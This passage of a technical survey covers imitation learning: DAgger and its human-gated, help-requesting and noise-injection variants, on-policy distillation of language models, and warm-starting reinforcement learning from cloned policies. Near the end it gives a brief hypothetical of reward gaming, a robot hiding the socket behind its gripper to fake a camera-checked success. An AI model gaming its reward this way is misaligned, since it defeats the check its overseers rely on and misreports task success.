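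To find out why, the researchers had five of the students steer the robot by hand and then label those same runs from video. The correlation between the students' labels and their own steering was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in or out; a perfect match would have given 1.

The likely reason is that people control things by feedback. A driver turns the wheel a little, feels the car respond and adjusts. Someone labelling a video has to guess how far to turn without finding out what the turn would have done. Mixing the teacher's and clone's actions doesn't solve this. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that when a computer carries out only some of a person's commands, the machine feels sluggish, and people tend to overcorrect. Pilots who overcorrect like this can set an aircraft swinging.

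Bad labels may explain only part of the gap in the student experiment. The robot's failed runs led to positions that required backing up or changing direction sharply, and these movements are harder to learn than a clean push. The DAgger clones also had a higher error on held-out data, at 3.4 millimetres per movement compared with 2.1.

### Letting the person take over

In HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, the clone drives until the person judges that it is in trouble. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the clone. Only these *interventions* become training data, so every recorded action comes from someone who could feel its effect. The interventions also demonstrate how to recover.

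Kelly and colleagues tested this on weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. They trained a first clone on 10,000 recorded actions, then improved it in five rounds, each adding up to 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain cloning. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the clone was in control more of the time, perhaps because the lag the driver felt made the labels worse.

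They also tested the clones in a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. Over about a kilometre each, the plain clone left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger clone left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger clone did neither. By the 3/n rule, a kilometre without a collision is compatible with a rate of almost three collisions per kilometre, so this doesn't establish that HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the small amount of data. The difference in road departures between the plain clone's six and the HG-DAgger clone's zero is more suggestive.

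Takeovers only work if the person can spot trouble and respond in time. They also leave gaps in the data, because the person doesn't show what to do in the moments just before taking over, when a small correction would have been enough. Even so, robot projects have widely adopted takeovers. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes BC-Z, which used them to teach recovery across many tasks. The 2025 robot model π*0.6 combines human corrections with rewards. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's correction with the clone's action instead of switching control from one to the other.

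### Letting the clone ask for help

Watching every run is tiring and wastes most of the teacher's attention. The machine can instead call the teacher when a mistake is likely, either because it predicts that the teacher would disagree or because the clone is uncertain.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the clone's steering differs from the teacher's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. When it predicts a larger difference, the teacher takes over, and only those moments go into the training set. The second network has an easier task than the clone, because it might only need to learn that crowded roads are risky, not how to steer through them.

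SafeDAgger was tested in a racing simulator with a program as the teacher. The first clone couldn't reliably finish the test tracks alone. When a second network chose whether the clone or the teacher drove, the car finished every lap, with the teacher driving 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the clone finished every lap alone. DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples, drawn at random from its runs. But each test was at most three laps on each of three tracks, and nine clean laps are only enough to conclude that the failure rate is below about 28% per lap.

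A person, unlike a program, needs warning before taking over, so Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicted disagreement one second ahead. They saw a similar trend.

Uncertainty is the other possible trigger. EnsembleDAgger trains several clones on the same data and measures how much their actions differ. They should disagree more in unfamiliar situations. Choosing how much disagreement to allow is hard. Kelly and colleagues set the threshold by averaging the clones' disagreement at the moments when human drivers took over, using the last quarter of the takeovers. The simulated car had 7.5 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations above this threshold, against 0.6 below it.

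*Physical AI* notes that these thresholds determine how often the robot asks for help, so the method depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind them. Clones trained on the same recordings can also share a mistake. If they have all learned to brake only when the brake light is on, they will agree not to brake while it is off, and the robot will not ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) also has the robot request guidance only when needed, to reduce the teacher's mental load.

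### Disturbing the teacher instead

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) can also record recoveries without letting the clone drive. It adds random errors to the teacher's commands during the demonstrations, so the car swerves a little and the teacher corrects it. The recording pairs the new situation with the teacher's correction and never uses the random error as a label.

The errors should resemble the ones that the clone will make. DART therefore trains a clone on a first batch of demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the teacher's. For actions with several parts, it uses the covariance

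Σ = average of (clone's action − teacher's action)(clone's action − teacher's action)ᵀ

which captures the size of the errors and also which of them occur together. It then draws random errors with this covariance, scaled up if the engineer expects the clone to do worse once it is in control. For example, if the clone's steering is typically off by 2 degrees, tripling the variance gives disturbances of about 3.5 degrees.

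On four simulated walking machines with an automatic teacher, DART's clones did as well as DAgger's. During training on the most complex machine, a humanoid, DART's disturbances lowered the teacher's reward by only 5%, whereas the clones that DAgger put in control got over 80% less reward than the teacher. DART also took a third of DAgger's computing time, because it retrained less often. Equal noise in every direction worked badly, so matching the noise to the clone's errors seems to matter.

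Four people then used DART to teach a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each clone learned from 40 demonstrations, the first 10 without noise. Plain cloning succeeded 49% of the time. DART succeeded 79% of the time when the noise had three times the measured variance. With six times the variance it succeeded 72% of the time, and that much noise may have been too much for the people to handle.

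### Choosing a method

| | What the teacher has to do | Risk while collecting data |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Answer for every situation in every run | High at first, since a poor clone is in control |
| Takeovers | Watch every run and act when needed | Depends on how fast the person reacts |
| Requests for help | Be available and act when called | Depends on whether the system notices trouble |
| DART | Demonstrate as usual, with disturbances | Low, since the teacher stays in control |

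DAgger is a strong choice if the teacher is a program and the clone runs in a simulator, because answers take little effort to get and crashes do no harm. When a person teaches a real machine, it makes sense to disturb the first demonstrations with random noise and then collect takeovers. The noise makes the first clone safer to supervise, and the takeovers supply corrections for mistakes that the noise doesn't reproduce. Having the clone request help makes more sense later, once there are enough takeovers to set the threshold for asking and too many machines for people to watch.

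### A language model that grades another's writing

The biggest application of DAgger's idea is now in large language models, which write one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. A small model trained on a larger one's answers also suffers from distribution shift, because an early mistake can leave it continuing a sentence that the larger model would never have written. Ross and colleagues had already tried DAgger on a similar problem, reading handwritten words letter by letter with the previous guess as an input, and it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

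Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, explicitly treat the problem as imitation with a teacher who can answer questions. In *on-policy distillation*, the clone writes an answer, and the teacher then computes how probable it would have found each token, given everything the clone had written before it. One common score for a token yₜ is

log p_teacher(yₜ | earlier text) − log p_clone(yₜ | earlier text)

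If the clone gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is about +0.6 and the token becomes more likely. Unlike DAgger, the usual version trains on fresh text and doesn't keep the old answers.

DAgger's main drawbacks are that a human teacher tires of labeling the states the clone visits, and that a poorly trained clone can cause harm while it is in control. Neither applies when the teacher and clone are both language models, because the teacher can grade a whole answer in a single pass and a bad sentence written in training harms nobody.

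The teacher's grades also help locate where a mistake begins. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, includes a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The clone treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from the earlier text. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer would have penalised every token equally.

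In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, clones with 77 to 800 million weights learned from a teacher with about 3 billion. Their method's average improvement over the starting clone was 2.1 times that of older distillation methods for summaries, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic.

Results from 2025 made the method popular. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team, whose small model scored 55.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems after copying teacher-written text. Reinforcement learning raised that 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines raised a clone's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that reaching 70% by copying more teacher-written text would have required increasing the number of prompts from 400,000 to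 about 2 million.

These savings don't include the training needed to create the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines improved a model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a copy of the original model. The copy caught up in under 10 steps because reinforcement learning had already found the behavior it needed to imitate.

By 2026, developers were using the method to combine several teachers. They started from one general model, trained a separate copy for each skill with reinforcement learning, and then distilled these specialists into a single clone, sending each prompt to the specialist for its subject. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of whether training on the clone's own text helps. It used specialists in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering, and measured results on a scale where 0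 is the starting model and 1 is the level of the specialists. Training on the clone's own text reached 0.937, compared with 0.824 for training on text written by the specialists and 0.882 for reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once.

The advantage was largest in software engineering, where the clone solved 50.4% of problems, compared with 45.8% with specialist-written text. These tasks require many steps, so compounding error may well explain the gap. But specialist-written text gave the better result on one of the two instruction-following tests, 80.95% against 77.89%. Ma and colleagues also applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with 309 billion weights. The resulting model matched or beat the specialists on five of seven tests and fell at most 2.2 points short on the others.

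Other developers have since used variations of this method. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model distilled from twelve specialists, using the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step. *Motif 3* (2026) describes one distilled from seven, using only the teacher's probability for the token the clone wrote. Neither model was rewarded for getting the task right during this stage, so the teachers' probabilities were the only training signal.

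A teacher with higher test scores doesn't always help. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher and clone must have compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the clone hasn't already met in training. The need for compatible reasoning may help explain why training all the specialists from the clone's own starting point works well. The clone must also write reasonable text from the start, since the teacher can only grade what the clone produces. Most developers therefore start with ordinary cloning, as DAgger does.

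*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that new teachers can also damage old skills. One remedy, which NVIDIA used for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, is to add an earlier version of the clone as the teacher for subjects that no specialist covers. Thinking Machines had tried something similar after training a model on internal company documents. The training raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then brought the instruction score back to 83% and raised the company score to 41%.

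## Starting reinforcement learning from the clone

All the corrections in the previous section came from a teacher. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward, so it can continue after the teacher can no longer help. But a controller that starts by acting at random may never receive a reward to learn from.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for pushing a plug into a socket and 0 otherwise. A simple learner performs a batch of runs and subtracts the batch's average reward from each run's reward. It then makes a run's actions more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. If random movements never get the plug in, every result is 0 and the robot's behaviour doesn't change. A clone that succeeds one time in twenty produces about five successes in a hundred runs. With five successes, the average is 0.05, so each success counts for +0.95 and each failure for −0.05,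 and training favours the movements that led to the successes. The chance that all hundred runs fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

### A Minecraft player trained on videos

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) compared starting reinforcement learning from a random network and from a clone in Minecraft. The controller used a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, and made 20 decisions a second. It had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires chopping wood, making a series of tools, smelting iron and finding diamonds. A proficient player usually needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

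Even the first step, collecting one log, is nearly impossible by luck. It takes 60 attack actions in a row, with the player already facing a tree. A random controller that attacks at half of its decisions has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this on any given try. At 20 decisions a second, it would take nearly four billion years on average to succeed.

Baker and colleagues wanted to train a clone on online videos of people playing, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. So they paid people to play while software logged their actions, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring a key press is much easier when the next frames show its effect. The network got 90.6% of key presses right. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of video and trained a clone on the result. They then trained this general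 clone further on videos of the first few minutes of play to get a second, "early-game" clone.

The general clone was a poor player. In an hour, it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each item on the way to the pickaxe, with larger rewards for later items:

| Starting point | Reward | What the controller learned to obtain |
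|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Sticks occasionally, logs never reliably |
| General clone | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and a furnace, but no smelted iron |
| Early-game clone | 25 | Diamonds in almost 20% of runs, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

The random start failed even though the reward gave partial credit for every log. Baker and colleagues ran each experiment only once, because each took about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to luck. The cloned starts also had a penalty, covered in the next section, for departing from the clone's behavior, while the random start had a bonus for acting unpredictably. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, explains the result by saying that emulating people is probably a much better way to explore than acting at random.

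A clone helps with exploration only if it sometimes takes the next useful step. The general clone failed to smelt iron, although its training videos included players smelting. Baker and colleagues think the clone was too unlikely to smelt, even when it had the right materials.

### What to carry over

The Minecraft experiment started reinforcement learning with the clone's weights. An engineer can also carry over the demonstrations, use the clone as a guide, or train a critic in advance.

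Many of them store every step they take in a *replay memory*, as an observation o, an action a, a reward r and the next observation o′, so that they can train on each step many times. They use it to train a critic, Q(o, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a. Each update moves Q(o, a) towards

r + 0.99 · Q(o′, a′)

where a′ is the controller's next action and the factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The controller, which this literature calls the *actor*, then shifts towards actions with higher estimates.

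**Demonstrations in the replay memory.** *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) introduced DQfD, which trains on demonstrations before its first run and keeps them permanently in its replay memory. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) explains that DQfD also gives them extra priority when it draws examples from the memory. A demonstration shows only one action per situation and gives no evidence about the others, so ordinary critic training would not be enough at the start. DQfD therefore adds a second loss, used only on demonstrations, that pushes the estimate for the teacher's action above those for all other actions. Over the first million steps, DQfD did better than a similar learner without demonstrations on 41 of 42 Atari games. The other learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up.

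Pretraining is optional. The method in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), RLPD, starts from random weights and draws half of each training batch from earlier data and half from new runs. It makes many updates per step and normalises the signals inside the critic to limit extreme estimates for unfamiliar actions. Across 30 tasks, it performed up to 2.5 times as well as earlier methods, and the exact proportion of old data mattered little. *SERL* (2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, builds on RLPD because RLPD learns from few trials, takes in earlier data easily and is simple to debug. The earlier data must include rewards, but for a task like inserting a plug, this may only mean marking the last step of each demonstration as a success.

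**The clone as a guide.** In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), an existing controller acts for the first h steps of each run, then the learner takes over. At first the controller does nearly the whole task. Whenever the two together perform well enough, h shrinks, until the learner acts alone.

A lock with two buttons shows why this helps. Suppose the lock opens after ten correct presses and one wrong press ends the run. Random pressing succeeds on average once in 1,024 runs. If a guide makes the first nine presses, the learner finds the tenth in about two runs. The guide then makes only the first eight, and the learner finds the ninth in about two more runs. Working backward this way, the learner finds the whole sequence in about 20 runs. For a lock with 60 presses, the learner needs about 120 runs with the guide and about 10¹⁸ with random pressing.

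Uchendu and colleagues proved a more general version. Simple random exploration can need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the horizon. With a guide that reaches the situations the best controller would reach, the number grows only as a power of the horizon, even if the guide takes wrong actions in those situations.

In simulated tests of robot grasping with 20 demonstrations, a clone picked up an object in 19% of trials, and a standard learner with the demonstrations in its memory never succeeded. The same learner reached 91% when the clone guided it. On the harder task of picking up a particular object, the clone scored 5%, the standard learner 29% and the guided learner 54%. The advantage mostly disappeared with 20,000 demonstrations, when the clone alone scored 92% on the easier task and the guided learner 95%. But in a simulated door-opening task with a full data set,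 adding a guide to another learner lowered its average score from 50 to 29.

Choosing h at random for each run eventually worked about as well as shrinking it gradually, although it was slower early on. This suggests that the guide helps mainly by bringing the learner to good situations, in whatever order. A guide that stays still in a maze would instead hold the learner back until h had shrunk.

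A large robot model can guide learning without controlling the robot. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) occasionally query a vision-language-action model for the direction the robot should move. Training rewards the learner for moving in a similar direction but lets it choose how far. The software queries the model less often as rewards improve and stops permanently once learning is clearly under way. In several of their six simulated tasks, this cut the number of interactions needed by more than half. The method also produces a small, fast controller from a model that may be too slow for precise work.

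**Training a critic in advance** is the most disputed option. It requires recordings that include rewards, and Uchendu and colleagues note that a critic needs examples of both good and bad behaviour, which successful demonstrations alone don't provide.

| Carry over | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The clone's weights | The clone sometimes succeeds, and the learner can train its network | Early updates can destroy the skill |
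| The demonstrations | The demonstrations are much better than the clone | Old data can slow later improvement |
| The clone as a guide | There are few demonstrations, or nobody can retrain the clone | A poor guide delays learning |
| A pretrained critic | The recordings include varied actions and their rewards | Its estimates may not fit the new controller |

Many projects combine several of these.

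### Why a good clone can get worse

Loading the clone's weights into an actor whose critic is untrained often destroys the cloned behaviour. Suppose the clone correctly steers 2 degrees left into a bend. The critic's estimates are arbitrary, and the highest might be for 10 degrees right. Training then shifts the actor towards 10 degrees right, and the car leaves the road. The crashes eventually correct the critic's estimates, but by then the actor may have lost the behaviour it copied.

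Uchendu and colleagues demonstrated this by training an actor to a medium level and then replacing its critic with a new one, after which the actor's performance declined. To avoid a similar problem in Minecraft, Baker and colleagues initially set the weights in the last layer of their value function to zero, so that its first estimates were all the same. This appeared to prevent destructive updates early in training.

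A pretrained critic can also cause a drop. It usually comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains on recorded actions and rewards without any new runs. A critic trained this way can badly overrate actions missing from the recordings. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, prevents this by lowering the estimates for those actions. The drop starts when the controller begins to act and its actions differ slightly from the recorded ones.

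Suppose the plug is almost in the socket and the true expected reward is 0.9. The controller's next action isn't in the recordings, so the critic estimates only 0.2. The update then pulls the estimate for the current action, a good one, towards 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.2. Later updates pass the low value back to earlier actions in the run. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "downward spiral".

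Zhou and colleagues observed this collapse in a simulated kitchen when they discarded the recordings after pretraining. Controllers trained with CQL or IQL, two common methods, almost stopped succeeding and never recovered. Keeping the recordings in the training batches prevented the collapse, but it slowed later improvement so much that RLPD often learned faster from random weights. Zhou and colleagues distinguish unlearning, a temporary drop in performance that they consider sometimes unavoidable, from forgetting, which destroys the benefit of pretraining.

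### Preventing the drop

One remedy is to limit how pessimistic the pretrained critic can be. *Cal-QL* (2023) modifies CQL so that its estimates don't fall below the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the recordings. If that policy earned 0.6 from some situation, the critic's estimates for that situation should stay at or above 0.6. In kitchen, robot-hand and camera-based tasks, Cal-QL reduced the initial drop and recovered quickly. In mazes, unmodified CQL had no initial drop, because the recordings already covered a wide range of situations. *Cal-QL* also reports that using a larger share of old data generally slowed improvement. In Zhou and colleagues' kitchen test, which kept no old data, Cal-QL recovered from its drop but hardly improved on its starting performance.

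Zhou and colleagues' remedy, WSRL, first runs the pretrained controller for 5,000 steps with its weights frozen and stores the data in an empty replay memory. An ordinary learner then takes over, without the pessimism of CQL. The warm-up data contain the actions the controller actually takes, so the critic can correct its estimates for those actions before errors in them do much harm. Without the warm-up, learning was worse or much less consistent in three environments. Replacing the warm-up data with the same amount of old data also gave worse results, so the benefit comes from running the current controller.

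WSRL worked on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. Pretraining gave a controller that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, with the same earlier data in its memory, succeeded in none after 50 minutes. The data came from an earlier reinforcement learning run, so they included many mistakes. A team with only clean human demonstrations might get a different result. Twenty successes in a row are also compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, as explained in the previous section.

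A team can also start with a new critic and train it briefly before it has much influence. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a separate phase in which the new critic trains on old and new data. The learner then uses a weighted combination of the old and new critics. In the paper's version of RLPD, the phase lasts 25,000 steps, followed by 275,000 steps of normal learning.

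The most cautious version freezes the actor while the new critic trains. This guards against the arbitrary steering in the example above, but some learners may not need it. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warmed up a new critic on the recordings for only 0.5% of the total training. Letting the critic influence the actor during this time generally led to better performance later, especially on the harder tasks, which was contrary to what they expected. An imitation loss also held their actor near the clone, which may be why the barely trained critic did no harm.

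### Whether to pretrain the critic at all

For a long time, researchers usually pretrained the critic along with the actor. Zhou and colleagues had already tested the two separately and found that starting from the pretrained actor was crucial for fast learning, but the pretrained critic helped mainly in mazes. They suggest that the maze recordings covered more situations and so produced a better critic.

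*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialized critics, starting from the same cloned policy. On six simulated robot tasks, pretraining the critic gave little or no benefit, and on several it slowed learning. Any early advantage disappeared as training continued.

They think the reason is that a pretrained critic estimates the reward that follows if the *clone* acts from then on. Suppose a robot can grip a cup by the handle or by the rim, and the clone usually drops cups that it holds by the handle. The critic will correctly give the handle a low estimate for the clone. But that estimate is misleading for the controller that reinforcement learning is meant to produce, which might carry the cup by the handle without trouble.

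To check that a weak clone wasn't the cause, Dong and colleagues trained one to nearly 100% success and pretrained its critic until the critic stopped changing. Its preferences among actions were close to those of a critic from finished reinforcement learning, but still different. Three attempts to improve the critic using only the recordings did not change later performance. Running several clones, trained on the same kind of data but with different networks, random starting weights or subsets of the recordings, gave the critic a wider range of actions to compare. This improved performance by a factor of 1.26 on average over plain critic pretraining.

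Li, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with four learning algorithms on eight groups of tasks. They trained only the actor on the recordings, then added a new critic and gave it the short warm-up. This generally matched or beat the usual method. One algorithm gained the most on a puzzle task, where its success rate rose from below 40% to about 70%. The two methods gave mostly the same results on three other robot tasks. The researchers also illustrated the problem with a small grid world, but this adds little evidence for their idea because they deliberately gave its recordings misleading values.

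These results are compatible with the finding that an untrained critic can ruin a good actor, because the 2026 learners limit the damage the critic can do. Dong and colleagues' learner keeps the clone and trains a small second network to adjust its actions within a fixed limit. It then takes whichever of several original and adjusted actions has the highest estimate. Most of Li, Zhang and colleagues' learners use an imitation loss. An actor without such limits still needs some protection from an untrained critic.

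It's less clear why critic pretraining helped in Zhou and colleagues' maze tasks. Wide coverage can't fully explain it, since many of Li, Zhang and colleagues' recordings were also full of varied and failed attempts. For a clone trained on successful demonstrations, a new critic with a short warm-up seems the better default, because it takes less computation and did at least as well in most of the 2026 tests.

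### Whether to trust the policy or the data

WSRL keeps the pretrained policy and throws away the recordings, while RLPD keeps the recordings and starts with random weights. Each is much better than the other on some tasks. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing between them by comparing the pretrained policy's average reward with the average reward in the recordings.

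If the policy is clearly better than the recordings, training should preserve the policy, for example with warm-up runs. If the recordings are clearly better, training should keep using them. If the two are about equal, either approach should work. In every case, the learner must remain free enough to improve.

Li, Ni and colleagues tested this on 21 combinations of task and data, each with three kinds of pretraining, including behavioural cloning. That made 63 cases:

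| Before reinforcement learning | Cases | Preserving the policy won | No clear difference | Keeping the data won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Data better | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The prediction was right in 45 cases, or 71%, and the opposite of the truth in three. Preserving the policy was the best choice in only 27 cases, so the comparison is informative. The prediction did poorly when the two were about equal, though most of the differences in those cases were small.

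When the pretrained policy was better than the recorded data, warm-up runs beat continued pessimism in 27 of 32 cases, because pessimism prevented the early drop in performance but also limited later improvement. Resetting the network to random weights beat keeping the pretrained weights in 13 of the 23 cases where the data were better than the policy. Starting from random weights can therefore work better than starting from a bad policy, as long as the learner keeps the good recordings.

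This matters for clones because compounding errors can make a clone much worse than its demonstrations. If the teacher succeeds every time and the clone succeeds one time in twenty, the engineer should keep the demonstrations in the replay memory and test whether the clone's weights help at all. A clone of a mediocre teacher may be as good as its demonstrations, in which case the choice between the demonstrations and the weights matters less.

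### Why the best clone may not be the best starting point

The clone with the highest success rate is not always the best one to start reinforcement learning from, as the Minecraft project shows. Besides the early-game clone, Baker and colleagues made a house-building clone by training the general clone on recordings of people who had ten minutes to build a basic house. Before reinforcement learning, the house-building clone played far better than the early-game clone. It made wooden and stone tools, and 213 times as many crafting tables as the general clone, while the early-game clone made 2.5 times as many.

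In preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning at first improved faster when it started from the house-building clone. But after 800,000 runs the early-game clone was slightly ahead and showed signs of smelting iron, so Baker and colleagues used it for the main experiment. They don't establish why the early-game clone did better, but one plausible explanation is that people building a simple house from wood, sand and dirt have little reason to smelt iron, so training on their recordings made that already rare behaviour even rarer.

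Reinforcement learning depends on what a clone does occasionally as well as what it usually does, because a rare action can become common only if the learner tries it. The clone's success rate doesn't measure this variety. Two clones might both succeed 20% of the time, but one might make the same mistake in every failed run while the other tries something different each time. Starting from the second clone gives the learner a wider range of actions to learn from.

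A clone's prediction error isn't a reliable guide to how well it will do after reinforcement learning. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies of language models in which a lower training loss sometimes went with worse results after fine-tuning, because the model had become overconfident. A regression clone is an extreme case of this overconfidence. It always gives the same action for the same observation, so any variety in its actions has to come from noise added later.

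### Covering the teacher's actions

Wagenmaker and colleagues propose a more useful property to look for, which they call *demonstrator action coverage*. A clone has coverage γ if, for every action a and every situation o,

π_clone(a | o) ≥ γ · π_teacher(a | o)

If γ = 0.5 and the teacher takes some action 10% of the time, the clone must take it at least 5% of the time. With a smaller γ, the learner may take longer to encounter the action, and if γ is 0, it may never do so.

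Ordinary cloning can easily produce a γ of 0. Suppose the teacher takes an action 10% of the time in some situation, and the recordings contain that situation 20 times. The chance that the action is missing is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

A clone fitted to those counts gives the action a probability of zero. If a task has ten such situations, the chance that at least one action is missing is about 73%. A missing action might be the one the task requires, and a learner that only repeats the clone's choices will never try it.

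Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning can be unable to improve a clone trained on too few demonstrations. They constructed a pair of tasks in which, with probability at least one half, such a clone never takes a necessary action. Running that clone, for however long, can't distinguish the two tasks, so reinforcement learning can't even match the teacher.

Adding some random actions in every situation would fix this, but it would also introduce mistakes where the clone would otherwise choose the right action. With five possible actions, giving each one a probability of at least 4% means acting at random a fifth of the time. The clone would then choose a wrong action 16% of the time in those situations. If a run has 100 such steps and a single wrong action ruins it, the clone will almost never finish.

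*Posterior behavioural cloning* adds randomness only where the recordings leave doubt about what the teacher would do. For a task with A possible actions, it replaces the plain fraction of recordings with

(count of the action + 1) / (total count + A)

Adding one imaginary recording of each action gives the average over all the teachers that could have produced the recordings, if every teacher was equally plausible beforehand. With five actions and 20 recordings, an action that was never recorded gets a probability of 1/25, or 4%. With 2,000 recordings, all of the same action, the other four actions together get about 0.2%.

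Even 0.2% adds up over a long run, so the formal guarantee applies to a mixture that is mostly the plain clone. For five actions (A = 5) and a horizon of 100 (H = 100), the posterior has a weight of 1/100 and the missing action has a probability of 0.04%, which is low but lets the learner find it. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that such a mixture keeps the same performance guarantee as plain cloning, with a coverage of roughly 1/(A + H) for the teacher's less common actions, and that no method with that guarantee can achieve coverage much better than 1/A.

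Robot movements are continuous, so there is nothing to count. The practical version instead trains a group of networks, each on a random resampling of the demonstrations, and measures how much their answers differ in each situation. It then trains the final clone on the recorded actions plus random noise:

a + α · w, where w has the covariance of the networks' answers

The weight α is usually 1. The clone learns the recorded action almost exactly where the networks agree, and a range of actions around the recorded one where they disagree. DART, from the previous section, also measures a covariance and adds noise, but it uses the noise to disturb the machine and records the teacher's correction. Posterior cloning needs no new recordings because it adds the noise to the training targets. The final clone must represent a spread of actions, so Wagenmaker and colleagues used diffusion models.

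They compared three clones on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. For the reinforcement learning stage, they ran each clone on a task, labelled the runs as successes or failures, and trained a critic on them. The robot then sampled several actions from the clone at each step and carried out the one with the highest estimate. The average success rates were:

| | Clone alone | After 1,000 runs | After 2,000 runs |
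|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Same noise everywhere | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Posterior cloning | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The plain and posterior clones were almost equally good at the start, so no one could have told from their success rates which was the better starting point. The gains were smaller on three simpler tasks, and on one of them uniform noise was slightly better after 1,000 runs. With two other reinforcement learning methods, posterior cloning needed roughly half as many samples as plain cloning to reach 75% success on some of these tasks.

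On a real robot arm, they trained both kinds of clone on ten demonstrations of putting a toy ear of corn in a pot. They then gave each clone 100 runs of practice on that task, and 100 on picking up a banana, which was not in the demonstrations:

| | Plain cloning, before and after | Posterior cloning, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Corn in pot | 3/20, then 5/20 | 7/20, then 13/20 |
| Pick up banana | 2/20, then 10/20 | 4/20, then 16/20 |

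With only 20 trials for each figure, chance alone would produce a final gap as large as the gap for corn about 1 time in 40, and as large as the gap for banana about 1 time in 10. The results agree with the simulations, which are the stronger evidence.

Another experiment complicates the exploration argument. On a simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one clone to collect the practice runs and the other to propose actions afterwards. Success was 83% when the plain clone collected the runs and the posterior clone proposed the actions, about the same as when the posterior clone did both. With the roles swapped, success was 29%, lower than the 68% from using the plain clone for both. So on this task, the benefit came from giving the critic a wider choice of actions at the end, and the plain clone's runs were varied enough to train the critic.

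Coverage is sometimes necessary for matching the teacher, but it doesn't guarantee fast learning. A useful action with a probability of 0.04% comes up about once in 2,500 visits to a situation, and the learner may need to try it many times before it can tell from the rewards that the action is better. The definition of coverage also includes only actions that the teacher might take. If no teacher would choose the best action, the learner must discover it by exploring beyond the clone's actions.

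## Keeping the learner close to its teacher

Reinforcement learning changes a clone to raise its reward, and some of the changes are unwelcome. A robot that practises only plugging in chargers may forget how to open drawers, because opening them no longer affects the reward. A car that tries unfamiliar steering may crash. The reward may also be faulty. If a camera is used to check whether the plug is in the socket, the robot may learn to produce a false success by hiding the socket behind its gripper.

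The clone already opens drawers, rarely crashes and never hides the socket, so engineers often limit how much the learner's behaviour can differ from the clone's. The clone then serves as the *reference policy*. However, the limit can also rule out better behaviour.

### Measuring the distance

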